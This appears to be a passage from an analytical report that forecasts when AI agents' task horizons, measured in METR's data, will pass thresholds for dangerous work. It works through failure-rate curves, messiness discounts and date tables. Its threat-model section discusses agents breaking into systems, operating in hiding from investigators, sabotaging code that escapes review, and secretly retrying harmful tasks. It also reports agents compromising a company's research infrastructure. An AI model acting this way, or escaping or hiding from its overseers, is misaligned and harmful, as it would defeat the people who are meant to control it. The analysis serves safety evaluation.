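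Zhao's own estimates also suggest this, though less firmly. In the older of METR's two public data sets, the five strongest models all had 95% intervals for *k* entirely above 1, even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches. In the newer set, this held for three of the five models that allowed the comparison. When Zhao kept only the tasks on which METR had timed people, none of the ten strongest models had an interval entirely above 1. No model in any of the main analyses had an interval entirely below 1, so the data don't support the claim that failure rates decline.

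The assumptions are strong. Runs of the same task must be independent, which would not hold if a faulty server spoiled a whole batch. The spread of difficulty must not change with task length. Interpreting *k* as a description of what happens during a task also requires a long task to behave like a short one that continues for longer, but METR's data never show the same task at two lengths. A *k* above 1 could just mean that the difficulty of tasks for agents grows faster than the time people need to complete them.

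Accuracy at each step is more direct evidence. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), agents chose correctly at 58% of steps in the first third of a long run and 44% in the last third. The first mistake tended to come about a third of the way through, and agents rarely recovered from it, so many of the later errors probably followed from earlier ones. That would lower accuracy toward the end even if the risk of a first mistake stayed constant throughout the run.

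None of this alters the table of date shifts, which depends only on how success falls with length across tasks. It does alter how useful it is to divide a project up. Take a task twice as long as an agent's horizon and hand it to four fresh copies in turn, assuming that every copy starts with a clean slate and nothing gets lost between them:

| Failure rate within the task | Chance of success in one run | Chance if four copies each do a quarter |
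|---|---|---|
| Falls (*k* = 0.6) | 35% | 16% |
| Constant (*k* = 1) | 25% | 25% |
| Rises (*k* = 2) | 6% | 50% |

If Zhao's tentative finding holds, fresh copies working from notes are much more dangerous than we would estimate from one agent's horizon, and thresholds that assume an agent must do a long step in a single run may be too high. But the notes would have to be good. Khanal and colleagues tested ten models and found that adding a memory did not improve any model's scores on long tasks and made some models worse.

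In Zhao's model, with *k* set to match the factor of 2.3, allowing four attempts at the same task only about doubles the 50% horizon. If the attempts were independent, the horizon would increase by a factor of five to eight.

### Why there is no 99% horizon

METR publishes 80% horizons but nothing higher. It says that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, and that these would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and to time people on. The results would also be much more sensitive to the choice of method and to broken tasks. For example, if one task in a hundred has a grader that rejects correct answers, no agent can score above 99%.

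For an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the different curves imply exactly the same success rate only for 40-hour tasks.

| Curve | 99% horizon | Success on a 330-hour task | Success on a 2,000-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's constant failure rate | 35 minutes | 0.3% | practically zero |
| METR's, β = 1 | 24 minutes | 11% | 2% |
| METR's, β = 0.8 | 8 minutes | 16% | 4% |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 2 minutes | 9% | 0.07% |

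The existing data don't show whether METR's curve or the Weibull is right. Hamilton found that each fitted better for seven of the models, and that they give nearly the same horizons for success rates between 20% and 80%. Hamilton estimates that telling them apart where failures are as rare as one in 10,000 would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, and TH1.1 has 228. Ord gives the Weibull's 99% horizon as a twentieth of the one from METR's curve, which changes the date when agents reach a given 99% horizon by about 16 months, and calls these horizons "deeply uncertain". Pranay Mahendrakar reached a similar conclusion in an October 2026 preprint that Zhao discusses. Every forecast at high reliability depends on which curve is right, though the trend in 50% horizons hardly does.

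Careful analysts disagree even about the 80% horizon. Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted a model in which tasks of equal length vary in difficulty. The 80% horizon can then be the length at which an agent has an 80% chance of success on a task of average difficulty, or on a task picked at random. The two definitions agree at 50%, but at 80% they differ by a factor of ten or more, because hard tasks lower the average success rate more than easy ones raise it. For what seems to be Claude Opus 4.5, Moss's model gives about 110 minutes for an average task and 5 minutes for a random one, while METR's figure was 42 minutes. Moss's forecasts of when the 80% horizon will reach one month differ by 11 to 20 months depending on the definition.

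Moss first described METR's method as measuring the average task. METR's Thomas Kwa replied that it is closer to measuring a randomly chosen task, because the fit already pools every attempt at tasks of similar length, and Moss conceded the error. A statistician who works with METR had built a model similar to Moss's, but for recent agents it gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, while Moss's were a fraction of METR's. The results probably differ because Moss included tasks whose human times are only estimates, so errors in the estimates counted as differences in difficulty. It is not yet clear whether the published 80% horizons are too long or too short.

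All the date shifts also assume that horizons at every success rate double equally fast. Early data supported this, with doubling times of 212 days at 50% and 213 days at 80%, and METR expects higher rates to follow the same trend. Later data fit the assumption less well. From o3 to GPT-5, the 50% horizon grew by about half, but the 80% horizon only went from 20 to 25 minutes. In Zhao's fits to the newer data, the 80% horizon is about a quarter of the 50% horizon for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and only a tenth for Claude Opus 4.6. If the curves of success rate against task length really are getting shallower, horizons at useful levels of reliability are growing more slowly than the headline 50% horizon. But the fitting method can also produce shallow curves. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mathematical penalty in the original fits that made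 every curve shallower and generally lowered the 80% horizons.

Evidence from other tests also suggests that reliability lags behind accuracy. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) ran agents five times on each task, with reworded instructions, in a general assistant test and a customer-service test. The paper's announcement, *New Paper*, reports that accuracy improved substantially over 18 months while reliability improved only modestly. The paper's measure of reliability includes how well agents cope with faulty tools and judge their own chances of success, so it isn't equivalent to a 99% horizon.

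The missing 99% horizon matters less for a safety argument than for a business, because an agent rarely needs a 99% success rate to do harm. The 50% horizon is a fair guide when people would notice the first failure and would consider an agent dangerous once it had an even chance of success. But a strict limit on risk depends on success rates of 1% or less at very long tasks, so in those cases it makes sense to calculate the date with both Ord's curve and METR's. If the tolerated risk is 1% and every failure is noticed, the two dates differ by 14 to 20 months, and measuring the 50% horizon more precisely won't make them agree. Running long tasks dozens of times each, and building tasks that come in several lengths, would help much more.

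## Adjusting for messier real-world tasks

The best agents' 40-hour horizon comes from tasks that an evaluator built to be easy to score. Most work is harder to score, and agents do worse at it. One way to allow for this is to divide the measured horizon *h* by a messiness discount *k*. If *k* stays the same over time, the expiry date moves later by *D* × log₂(*k*), where *D* is the doubling time. If agents are also improving more slowly at real work, *k* grows every month and the measured *D* is too short.

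### How test tasks differ from work

METR designs its tasks to be self-contained and well specified so that they are fair to both agents and the people it times. Real work usually draws on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge and familiarity with the code. METR therefore says an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can do eight hours of a professional's ordinary job.

Kwa and colleagues described five other differences. Witkin quotes them in *Against the METR graph*, an essay in the AI publication Transformer, as evidence that the tasks are unrealistic. A computer has to be able to score every task, which makes the tasks less open-ended and limits the need for value judgments. No task involves coordinating or competing with other agents. Few require the agent to use a scarce resource sparingly, and very few heavily penalize a single mistake. The environment also usually stays the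 same unless the agent changes it.

Kwa and colleagues broke these differences down into 16 messiness factors and used them to score every task that takes a person at least a minute. No model in the study succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half. Witkin thinks there is a strong case for making this the main result instead of the famous graph.

But it is hard to tell from the 30% figure how much to shorten a time horizon for messier tasks. If the messier tasks were also longer, agents would have failed more of them anyway, so a fair comparison needs messy and clean tasks of equal length. The models were also much weaker than today's, with horizons of two hours at most. Even METR's messiest tasks are scored automatically, which makes them tidier than most office work.

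### What a passing score leaves out

An agent can pass every test and still hand in work that nobody would use. In follow-up work, METR found that agents' performance drops substantially when graders judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring. According to *ai time horizons double every seven months metr study shows* (2026), a short summary of METR's research, software maintainers rejected half of the code changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs. They objected to the quality of the code and to violations of their projects' conventions. (Maintainers turn down plenty of code written by people too, so not all of that half is a shortcoming of agents.)

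How much a rejection rate like this shortens an agent's horizon depends on the success rate required. Suppose maintainers reject half of all passing work, however long the task. An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours then produces acceptable work on a quarter of 40-hour tasks. It has no 50% horizon for acceptable work, because it would have to pass the tests every time. The discount shrinks at lower success rates. With a slope β of 1 on METR's success curve, the agent's 40% horizon falls from 60 hours to 10, a factor of 6, while its 10% horizon falls from 360 hours to 160, a factor of just over 2.

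In November 2026, METR added tasks that depend on judgment. In one, according to Newsroom America, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Both tasks are relevant to automated AI research because it requires judging which experiments are worth running.

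Models have improved on the design task, though. Newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". This is hard to reconcile with the staff's verdict, unless a model can clear the bar without being useful. Two verbal ratings can't give a doubling time, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

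### The case against the human times

Witkin concludes that METR's graph "cannot be saved", and the main complaint is about the people METR timed. In HCAST, the largest of METR's task collections, 140 engineers made 563 attempts. Kwa and colleagues used 286 successful attempts for 97 tasks, about three per task. METR found the engineers mainly through its staff's professional networks and paid them $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses. Witkin argues that most people earned more by working slowly, since the speed bonus went only to the fastest person on each task.

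Kwa and colleagues argued that the trend would matter even if every measurement were off by a factor of 10. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, an error that large would move the estimated date by 12 months. Witkin replies that the errors differ between short and long tasks. Specialists might do METR's long tasks much faster than the people it timed, but they could not do the short ones much faster. Correcting for this would bring the estimated lengths of the long tasks closer together and lengthen the doubling time.

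Suppose that specialists need the same time as METR's contractors for a one-hour task, but only 4 hours for a task that takes contractors 16. Growth from 1 hour to 16 in contractor time is four doublings, but in specialist time it is only two, so the doubling time is 7.2 months instead of 3.6. Witkin is right that such a gap changes the trend.

It doesn't necessarily change the expiry date, though. If the same pattern continues, a dangerous step that takes contractors 256 hours takes specialists 16. The horizon then has to grow from 16 to 256 contractor hours, which is four doublings of 3.6 months each, or from 4 to 16 specialist hours, which is two doublings of 7.2 months each. Both take about 14 months, as long as the threshold and the horizon are measured in the same kind of hours.

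Witkin's essay also suggests that time horizons have grown faster than measured. METR watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent 25% to 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit. If half of a 10-minute task is overhead, the work itself takes 5 minutes. A few minutes of overhead barely affect a 10-hour task. Subtracting the overhead would therefore shorten older agents' horizons and leave newer agents' horizons almost unchanged. Growth from 10 minutes to 10 hours would then count as about seven doublings instead of six, and the doubling time would be about 15% shorter.

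Witkin also notes that METR's error bars leave out uncertainty in the human times, which he expects to be enormous. ErnestScribbler included it and found that the horizon intervals widened by only 14%. That calculation covers random errors, but not a bias that affected everyone METR hired. Witkin also worries that models had seen the answers in training, but removing the public tasks changed most agents' horizons by only 5% to 10%.

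One commenter on the essay suggested that Witkin predict how much faster a differently chosen and paid group of engineers would be. METR or another research group could then test the prediction by timing such a group. A few dozen of these timings on the longest tasks would do more to resolve the disagreement than further argument about the existing timings.

### Success on work that employees delegate

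Companies that build agents can see how well the agents do on real assignments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers work that the company's researchers hand to coding agents. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents succeeded without help 23% of the time in March 2026 and 46% in October.

The success curve converts this rise into a doubling time. At a fixed task length, the odds of success are proportional to *h*^β, so

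$$\frac{h_{\text{Oct}}}{h_{\text{Mar}}} = \left(\frac{0.46/0.54}{0.23/0.77}\right)^{1/\beta} = 2.85^{\,1/\beta}$$

If β is 1, the horizon grew 2.85 times in seven months, which is 1.5 doublings, or one every 4.6 months. A lower β means a flatter curve, so the same rise in success requires a larger increase in the horizon. If β is 0.8, the doubling time is 3.7 months, almost exactly METR's figure.

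If agents succeed 46% of the time on tasks of about three hours, their 50% horizon is between two and two and a half hours, far shorter than the roughly 40 hours on METR's suite. On these figures, messiness seems to make horizons much shorter but to slow their growth little or not at all.

The weak point is that OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to delegate, and their choices change. Suppose agents succeed at 70% of the two-to-four-hour tasks that suit them and 10% of the rest. If suitable tasks went from 22% of the total in March to 60% in October, overall success would rise from 23% to 46% even if the agents hadn't improved. People who use agents every day do learn which tasks to give them and how to describe those tasks.

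The bias can also make the doubling time look too long. Once agents handle the routine jobs well, researchers start trying them on tasks they would never have delegated in March. Success then rises more slowly than ability, and the true doubling time is shorter than 4.6 months. Heavy use makes this more likely, since trying an agent on a task it will probably fail takes a researcher little effort. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 of coding agents a day.

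OpenAI could largely separate these effects by keeping a sample of tasks from March and giving them to the October agents. The instructions, files and permissions would have to stay the same, and someone would have to judge both sets of results by the same standard. Without such a test, 4.6 months is a reasonable central estimate, but it could be too high or too low by an unknown amount.

Results also vary widely by type of work. According to Udinmwen, the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). If both kinds of task take people equally long, and β is 1, the agents' horizon for the checks is 11 times their horizon for the coding. This gap within one company's research department is three and a half doublings, or about a year of progress at METR's rate.

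The short-episode argument is about agents working alone, so "without help" is the right condition. Help is common on longer tasks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes company figures for January to July 2026, in which more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one intervention. But an intervention doesn't prove that the agent would have failed. Some people step in because they are impatient or have changed their minds about what they want.

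### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

Naam reaches a much more skeptical conclusion from figures that OpenAI and Google have published about work inside the companies. Naam compares 80% horizons on that work with the horizons expected for the same models on METR's test, which Naam estimates from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score combining many benchmarks. The estimated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's, which comes from its documentation for the Gemini 4 Argon model.

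Naam also takes the longest converted horizon for any company's model on September 1, 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, so the internal 80% horizons must be about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

The comparison between matching models is the more reliable of the two. An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours has an 80% horizon of 10 hours if β is 1, and 7 hours if β is 0.8. Naam's conversion therefore gives a figure for September roughly three to four times what METR's own reading implies for November. The matching models give 6.6 hours (33 times 12 minutes), which is close to the 7-hour estimate. So a discount of 33 at 80% success is plausible, but much of the gap of 133 probably comes from the conversion and from comparing different models.

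Naam answers three objections, some more serious than others. One is that the Epoch index may not be the ideal measure, and the figures above support this objection for the larger ratios. Another is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. Naam uses little or no Anthropic data because Anthropic hasn't published anything as detailed. A lead for Anthropic wouldn't affect the ratios of 33 and 41, because each compares models from a single company. It would affect the date when the short-episode argument fails, because that date depends on the most capable agents.

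The third objection is that some delegated tasks may be impossible. An employee might ask an agent to fix a bug that doesn't exist, or forget to give it access to a file. METR screens out such tasks, which reduce an 80% horizon far more than a 50% one. Suppose 15% of delegated tasks are impossible. To succeed at 80% of all tasks, an agent must succeed at 94% of the possible ones. With a β of 1, this cuts the 80% horizon by 75% and the 50% horizon by 30%. If a fifth of tasks were impossible, no agent could have an 80% horizon.

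Impossible tasks could therefore explain a good part of the 33, but they would explain a widening gap only if employees are handing over more of them than before.

### How the discount depends on the success rate

OpenAI's two figures, 46% success on tasks of two to four hours and 80% at about 12 minutes, can be put on one curve if they describe the same agents and the same kinds of task. The curve that passes through both has a β of about 0.58, which is much flatter than on METR's tests. Its 50% horizon is about 2.2 hours. Here is how it compares with METR's 40 hours, using a β of 0.8 for METR's suite:

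| Success rate | Horizon on METR's tasks | Horizon on OpenAI's delegated tasks | Discount *k* | Delay at *D* = 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7 hours | 12 minutes | 35 | 18 months |
| 50% | 40 hours | 2.2 hours | 19 | 15 months |
| 10% | 620 hours | 92 hours | 7 | 10 months |

Messiness lowers reliability the most and the chance of an occasional success the least. This weakens a safety argument, because an agent that can retry a harmful task unnoticed needs to succeed only once. The adjustment for that agent should be near the bottom row, while a company deciding whether to trust agents with its research should use something like the top row. Applying Naam's 33 to the agent that can retry would put the expiry date about eight months too late.

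The bottom row is an extrapolation. Nobody has published success rates for delegated tasks of 92 hours, and if many long assignments are impossible for an agent working alone, the curve will drop faster than shown here.

### A fixed discount or slower growth

Naam's strongest claim is that the gap is growing. From June to October 2026, OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly than the converted benchmark horizons. If that continues, *k* isn't a constant, and METR's doubling time doesn't apply to real work.

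However, four months is a very short period, and by the rule given earlier, a growth estimate from it is about 2.3 times as uncertain as one from the seven months between March and October. If any error in the conversion from the Epoch index grew over time, it would also appear as a widening gap. The 80% horizon depends mainly on short tasks, where impossible requests and small misunderstandings cause a large share of the failures, so an agent could get much better at three-hour tasks while its 80% horizon hardly changed.

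That last point could reconcile Naam's finding with the rise from 23% to 46%. The success curve may have become flatter, so the 50% horizon grew as fast as METR's while the 80% horizon grew more slowly. The discount would then be growing at high success rates but roughly constant at the 50% success rate.

Kinniment and colleagues found similar doubling times on cheap and expensive tasks, which supports a fixed discount. Cost is only a rough proxy for messiness, though, because an expensive task can still have a clear standard for success. METR's July 2025 comparison of other fields also supports a fixed discount, since it found similar exponential trends across fields, but from very different starting points. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, each tenfold gap in time horizon puts a field 12 months behind.

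That comparison predates the recent acceleration, which Epoch AI found to be concentrated in programming and mathematics. A field that kept pace with software until mid-2025 may not have kept up since. Messy work is also likely to lag because developers find it harder to use reinforcement learning when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

Companies can make their work less messy by writing down what employees know but haven't recorded, adding automatic tests, and giving agents access to the conversations in which people made decisions. These changes become worth paying for once agents are good enough to benefit from them, so *k* could shrink even if the models stopped improving.

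The next table gives the number of months until the horizon reaches 330 hours, the threshold from the earlier example in which planning a six-month project is the hardest step.

| Starting point | *D* = 3.6 months | *D* = 4.6 months | *D* = 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours, no discount | 11 | 14 | 21 |
| 2.2 hours, as at OpenAI | 26 | 33 | 51 |

Slower growth matters more once there is a discount, because more doublings remain. Lengthening the doubling time from 3.6 to 7 months adds 10 months in the top row and 25 in the bottom row. For a threshold like this, the evidence best supports a fixed discount at 50% success, with a doubling time between 3.6 and 4.6 months. The seven-month column applies if Naam is right about the trend as well as the level.

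### Whether harmful tasks are messy

None of these corrections applies unless the dangerous work is messy too. This depends on the harm:

| | Breaking into a computer system | Automating AI research | Operating in hiding for months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the agent tell whether it succeeded? | Usually at once | For experiments, but not for choices of direction | Often only when it is too late |
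| Does anyone work against it? | Yes, if they notice | No | Yes |
| Can one mistake end the attempt? | Sometimes | Rarely | Yes |
| Closest evidence | METR's cybersecurity tasks | Tasks that AI researchers delegate | None |

Breaking into a system is close to the kind of work METR tests. The agent either gets access or it doesn't, and it can try many approaches without asking anyone to clarify the task. An intruder also starts with little knowledge of the system, as METR's contractors do. Real incidents suggest that the discount for break-ins is small. Help Net Security reported that on July 20, 2026, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. No one had simplified that infrastructure for testing. But we can't infer from the incident how long the same work would have taken a person, so we can't use it to estimate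 *k*.

OpenAI's figures are very direct evidence about automated research, because the delegated tasks are part of the work being automated. They show that much of this work is messy for agents. But the failure threshold depends on the hardest step that nobody can split into smaller ones, and that step probably requires judgment. An agent that monitors training runs well but designs poor experiments can't run a research program, though it can speed one up considerably. METR's judgment tasks are therefore the better guide to when the argument fails for full automation, while OpenAI's delegated tasks are the better guide to when research accelerates.

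An agent in hiding faces nearly everything that METR's tasks leave out. It has to compete with investigators, pay for its own computing power, and avoid making even one mistake while its surroundings change. Its horizon for this is very likely well below 40 hours. But the discount could be a factor of 10 or 1,000, which would take 12 or 36 months to make up at METR's rate of growth.

A flaw is harder to hide in code that looks odd to a maintainer, even if the code passes the tests. The high rejection rate therefore offers some protection against sabotage where people still review changes, but none where they have stopped. It matters little for weapons or malware, because people don't reject those for their style.

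An agent that wants to cause harm can also choose its method, so the threshold depends on whichever plan is easiest for the agent. That may be the cleanest plan, even if a person would find it slower. Suppose a messy plan has a hardest step of 100 hours and a discount of 19, and a clean plan has a hardest step of 500 hours and no discount. The messy plan needs a measured horizon of 1,900 hours and the clean one only 500, so the argument fails at 500 hours. Someone who applied the discount to the plan a human criminal would pick, and considered no other plan, would estimate the date of that failure about seven months too late.

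## Calculating a date range and checking the method against past forecasts

With all the corrections included, the date formula becomes

$$\text{months to expiry} = D\,\log_2\!\left[\frac{k\,T}{h}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}\right]$$

*T* is the failure threshold, *h* the 50% horizon, *D* the doubling time, *k* the messiness discount, *p* the success rate that matters and β the slope of the success curve. For clean tasks at 50% success, *k* is 1 and the last factor drops out, which leaves the formula given at the beginning. A negative result means the argument has already failed.

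The simplest calculation starts from a task horizon of 40 hours in November 2026. METR's interval for the latest doubling time is 2.1 to 4.9 months, and the long-run doubling time is seven months.

| Threshold | Doublings left | *D* = 2.1 months | *D* = 3.6 months | *D* = 4.9 months | *D* = 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours (a work month) | 2.1 | 4 months, March 2027 | 7 months, June 2027 | 10 months, September 2027 | 14 months, January 2028 |
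| 200 hours | 2.3 | 5 months, April 2027 | 8 months, July 2027 | 11 months, October 2027 | 16 months, March 2028 |
| 2,000 hours (a work year) | 5.6 | 12 months, November 2027 | 20 months, July 2028 | 28 months, March 2029 | 40 months, March 2030 |

The dates count from November, when METR published the reading. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) lists GPT-6 Astra among the models released in September, so counting from Astra's release would make every date about two months earlier.

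### Changing the assumptions for a one-month threshold

The next table keeps the threshold at 167 hours and the doubling time at 3.6 months, and varies the other assumptions. The second column shows how long a task today's best agents can do under each one.

| Assumption | Horizon now | Months from November 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean tasks, 50% success | 40 hours | 7 | June 2027 |
| Clean tasks, 80% success (β = 1) | 10 hours | 15 | February 2028 |
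| 13-fold messiness discount, 50% success | 3 hours | 21 | August 2028 |
| Clean tasks, 10% success (β = 1) | 360 hours | −4 | July 2026 |
| Messy tasks, 10% success | 92 hours | 3 | February 2027 |
| Clean tasks, 50% success, unreleased models three months ahead | 71 hours | 4 | March 2027 |

The 13 comes from a rough reading of OpenAI's figures, in which agents succeed at nearly half of the delegated tasks that take a person about three hours. Using the more careful estimate of 19 would add another two months. The messy row at 10% success uses the 92 hours calculated earlier from the same figures.

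The dates range from July 2026 to August 2028 almost entirely because they rest on different assumptions about what the agent would have to do and how often it would have to succeed, so measuring *h* more precisely would barely narrow the range. The 10% row applies to an agent that can secretly retry clean technical work, and in that row the argument stopped holding last summer. The August 2028 row applies to the question of when agents can take over a month of ordinary research.

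### Which error matters most

As shown earlier, an error of a factor *f* in the starting value or a correction moves the date by *D* × log₂(*f*). An error of *e* months in the doubling time moves it by *e* for every doubling still to go. The two are equally large when the number of doublings left is

$$n = \frac{D\,\log_2 f}{e}$$

The earlier range for the starting value, 13 to 120 hours, is a factor of three either way, which shifts the date by about six months. METR's interval for the doubling time is about 1.4 months either way. With these values, *n* is 4.1, which puts the crossover at a threshold of about 680 hours. If we also allow for a return to the seven-month pace, *e* rises to 3.4 months and the crossover falls to about 130 hours.

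The starting value is the main source of uncertainty for thresholds up to about 130 hours, and the doubling time is the main source for thresholds above 680 hours. Between those thresholds, which matters more depends on how likely one thinks a slowdown is. At 167 hours, the messiness discount matters more than either, because a factor of 13 shifts the date by 13 months.

A large correction adds doublings, which makes the date more sensitive to the doubling time. After a 13-fold discount, a 167-hour threshold is 5.8 doublings away, slightly further than a threshold of 2,000 hours with no discount. A return to the seven-month pace would then move the date from August 2028 to early 2030. How near a threshold is should therefore be judged by the doublings left after all corrections, not by its length in hours.

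Evaluators can use this to decide which measurements to fund. For near thresholds, timing more people on the long tasks in TH2 and measuring success rates on real work would help most. For distant thresholds, running older agents on TH2 would help more, because it would show whether the trend looks the same on a single set of tasks.

### Sampling all the inputs together

Changing one assumption at a time leaves out the cases in which several are wrong at once. A forecaster can include them by drawing every input at random, calculating a date and repeating this thousands of times. The starting value and the slope are hard to draw because they aren't independent. If the newest agents happened to get tasks that suited them, their measured horizons will be too high. This raises the end of the trend line and makes it steeper, and both errors make the calculated date too early.

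The effect is strong. In a regression on many agents released at even intervals, with independent errors, the correlation between the line's height at the end of the window and its slope is

$$\frac{W/2}{\sqrt{W^2/12 + W^2/4}} = \frac{\sqrt 3}{2} \approx 0.87$$

whatever the length *W* of the window. The table shows what this does to the 167-hour date on clean tasks, in months from November 2026.

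| Starting value | *D* = 2.1 months | *D* = 3.6 months | *D* = 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 hours | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 40 hours | 4 | 7 | 14 |
| 13 hours | 8 | 13 | 26 |

A high starting value tends to go with a short doubling time, so the most extreme dates in the table, in the top left and bottom right corners, are more likely than they would be if the two inputs were independent. A simulation that draws the inputs independently will therefore give a range that is too narrow.

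Published intervals don't contain enough information to fix this, because METR resamples tasks separately for each agent when it calculates the interval for a horizon. A simulation that keeps the correlation would go like this:

1. Redraw the tasks at random, and use the same redrawn set for every agent.
2. Add random errors to the human times. METR's March analysis used errors with a standard deviation of 1.05 in the natural logarithm for guessed times, and 0.78/√*n* for tasks with *n* successful timings.
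3. Multiply all the times by one shared factor, to allow for METR having hired unusually slow or fast people. ErnestScribbler's 2.3 is a sensible size for it. This error moves the starting value without changing the slope, so it weakens the correlation.
4. Refit each agent's success curve and then the trend line. Take the current horizon, the doubling time and β from this one refit.
5. Draw the future doubling time. In some runs it stays where the refit put it, in some it returns to about seven months, and in some each doubling takes less time than the last.
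6. Draw the threshold, giving each doubling between, say, 80 and 2,000 hours equal weight. Draw the success rate, and then a messiness discount suited to that rate.
7. Calculate the date.

After 10,000 runs, the useful output is the share of runs in which the argument has failed by each date, including runs in which it failed before the simulation began. An average date would hide those early failures, and a few very slow runs could make it years later.

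Steps 5 and 6 depend on judgment, because a simulation can't establish how likely a slowdown is or what a catastrophe requires. It only calculates what follows from the guesses put into it. Anyone publishing a simulation should therefore also give the dates for several fixed thresholds, so that readers who disagree about *T* can still use the rest of the analysis.

### Published crossing dates

Malo and colleagues, at the University of Utah, ran a partial version of this in October 2026. They were studying whether companies will start building software that they now buy, and wanted to know when agents could do a day's, a week's, a month's or a year's worth of skilled work. They fitted a line to METR's horizons since 2023 and found a doubling time of 129 days, with an interval of 102 to 154. They then resampled the models 10,000 times and fitted a new line each time, which keeps the correlation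 between the line's height and slope. They point out that this leaves out the uncertainty from METR's choice of tasks.

The dates below are for 50% success. Dates marked "about" are estimates that extend the slope of the source's trend line to task lengths for which the source gives no date.

| Length of task | Trend since 2023 | Trend since 2019 | 40 hours in November 2026, *D* = 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
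| Workday (8 hours) | about February 2026 | about autumn 2026 | already past |
| Work week (40 hours) | December 2026 | November 2027 | November 2026 |
| Work month (167 hours) | September 2027 (April 2027 to February 2028) | November 2028 | June 2027 |
| Work year (2,000 hours) | about December 2028 | about 2030 | July 2028 |

The work-week date can already be checked against a measurement. METR put the best agents at about 40 hours in November, a month before the date on the faster line and a year before the date on the slower one. The slower line also has agents reaching a workday's length several months after Claude Opus 4.6 measured 12 hours. The comparison is imperfect because the forecast comes from TH1.1 and the new measurement from TH2.

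Requiring 80% success makes Malo and colleagues' dates much later. At that success rate, the horizon reaches a work month between September 2028 and August 2030, depending on the trend, and a work year between January 2030 and August 2032. The equivalent calculation from METR's November reading gives February 2028 for the work month. The dates differ partly because Malo and colleagues used no models released after April 2026 and dropped every model with a horizon above 16 hours, as METR advises.

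METR's own extrapolation reaches 200 hours in July 2027, the date in the first table. It uses the same starting value and doubling time as the table, so it isn't independent support for that date.

Forecasts that don't use task horizons are a better check. Lifland and colleagues estimated when AI would be good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Extending the recent pace of progress gave July or September 2027. Extending the share of Anthropic's research that is automated gave late 2027, and extending staff's own reports of how much AI speeds them up gave mid-2028. Their full model gave February 2027 when they kept only the runs that matched METR's findings at Anthropic. These dates span about 16 months, although the same group produced them all in the same week. They fall around the dates for a work-month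 threshold on clean tasks, and mostly before the date that includes a messiness discount.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

In November 2025, METR projected that the horizons of OpenAI's models, starting from 2.7 hours, would stay below 20 hours for six months. That allowed for 2.9 doublings, or one every 2.1 months, about three times the long-run pace. The projection seems to have held. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and measured a horizon of 11 hours, and the highest measurement for any developer's model released by April was 17.4 hours, according to Malo and colleagues. But METR never published a horizon for GPT-5.5, and a different choice of tasks could have pushed the 17.4-hour estimate above 20. Even with an assumed pace that would have looked extreme against the long-run trend, the projection had little margin.

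Cotra's January 2026 forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year was a median, not a ceiling. It gave a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The November reading was already about 40 hours. In March, after Opus 4.6, Cotra guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

Compared with the November reading, the January median was 0.7 doublings too low and the March guess was 1.3 doublings too high. This comparison is a little unfair to the March guess. If Astra had a horizon of 40 hours in September and the trend continued, the best models would be at 70 to 80 hours at the end of December. The March guess would then be about half a doubling too high, and the January median more than one and a half doublings too low.

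METR's staff were not much closer. In an informal poll, about ten of them gave an average chance of 29% that the horizon would pass 32 hours by the end of 2026. (Around a dozen gave 68% for 16 hours.)

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, made the opposite mistake. It included a faster-than-exponential curve that put the 80% horizon at four hours at the end of 2025. GPT-5's horizon in August was 25 minutes, which a commenter in tdo's thread called strong evidence against the curve. By December the best reading was about 42 minutes, 2.5 doublings short of four hours. The AI Futures Project replied in the thread that the original model had a bug in the part that represents the speedup of AI research. Fixing the bug made the model fit past data much better but made its prediction for GPT-5 slightly worse.

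Good data support calling *AI 2027* either too fast or too slow, depending on the measure. Its curve was early, but by less than it seemed at the time. Malo and colleagues give an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours for the model with the 17.4-hour reading, which came out in April 2026. At the current pace, agents would have reached four hours about six weeks later, so the curve was roughly five months early. The scenario was late on another measure. Lifland and colleagues, some of whom wrote the scenario, calculate that AI is now speeding up AI research by as much as the scenario forecast for five months from now. Compared with work inside AI companies, the scenario again looks far too optimistic, since Naam finds that its 80% horizons are 111 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 114 times as long as Google's.

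Here is how the forecasts compare in doublings, which puts misses at different task lengths on one scale:

| Forecast | Predicted | Measured | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ryan_greenblatt's fast scenario for August 2025 | 8 hours | 2.3 hours | 1.8 too high |
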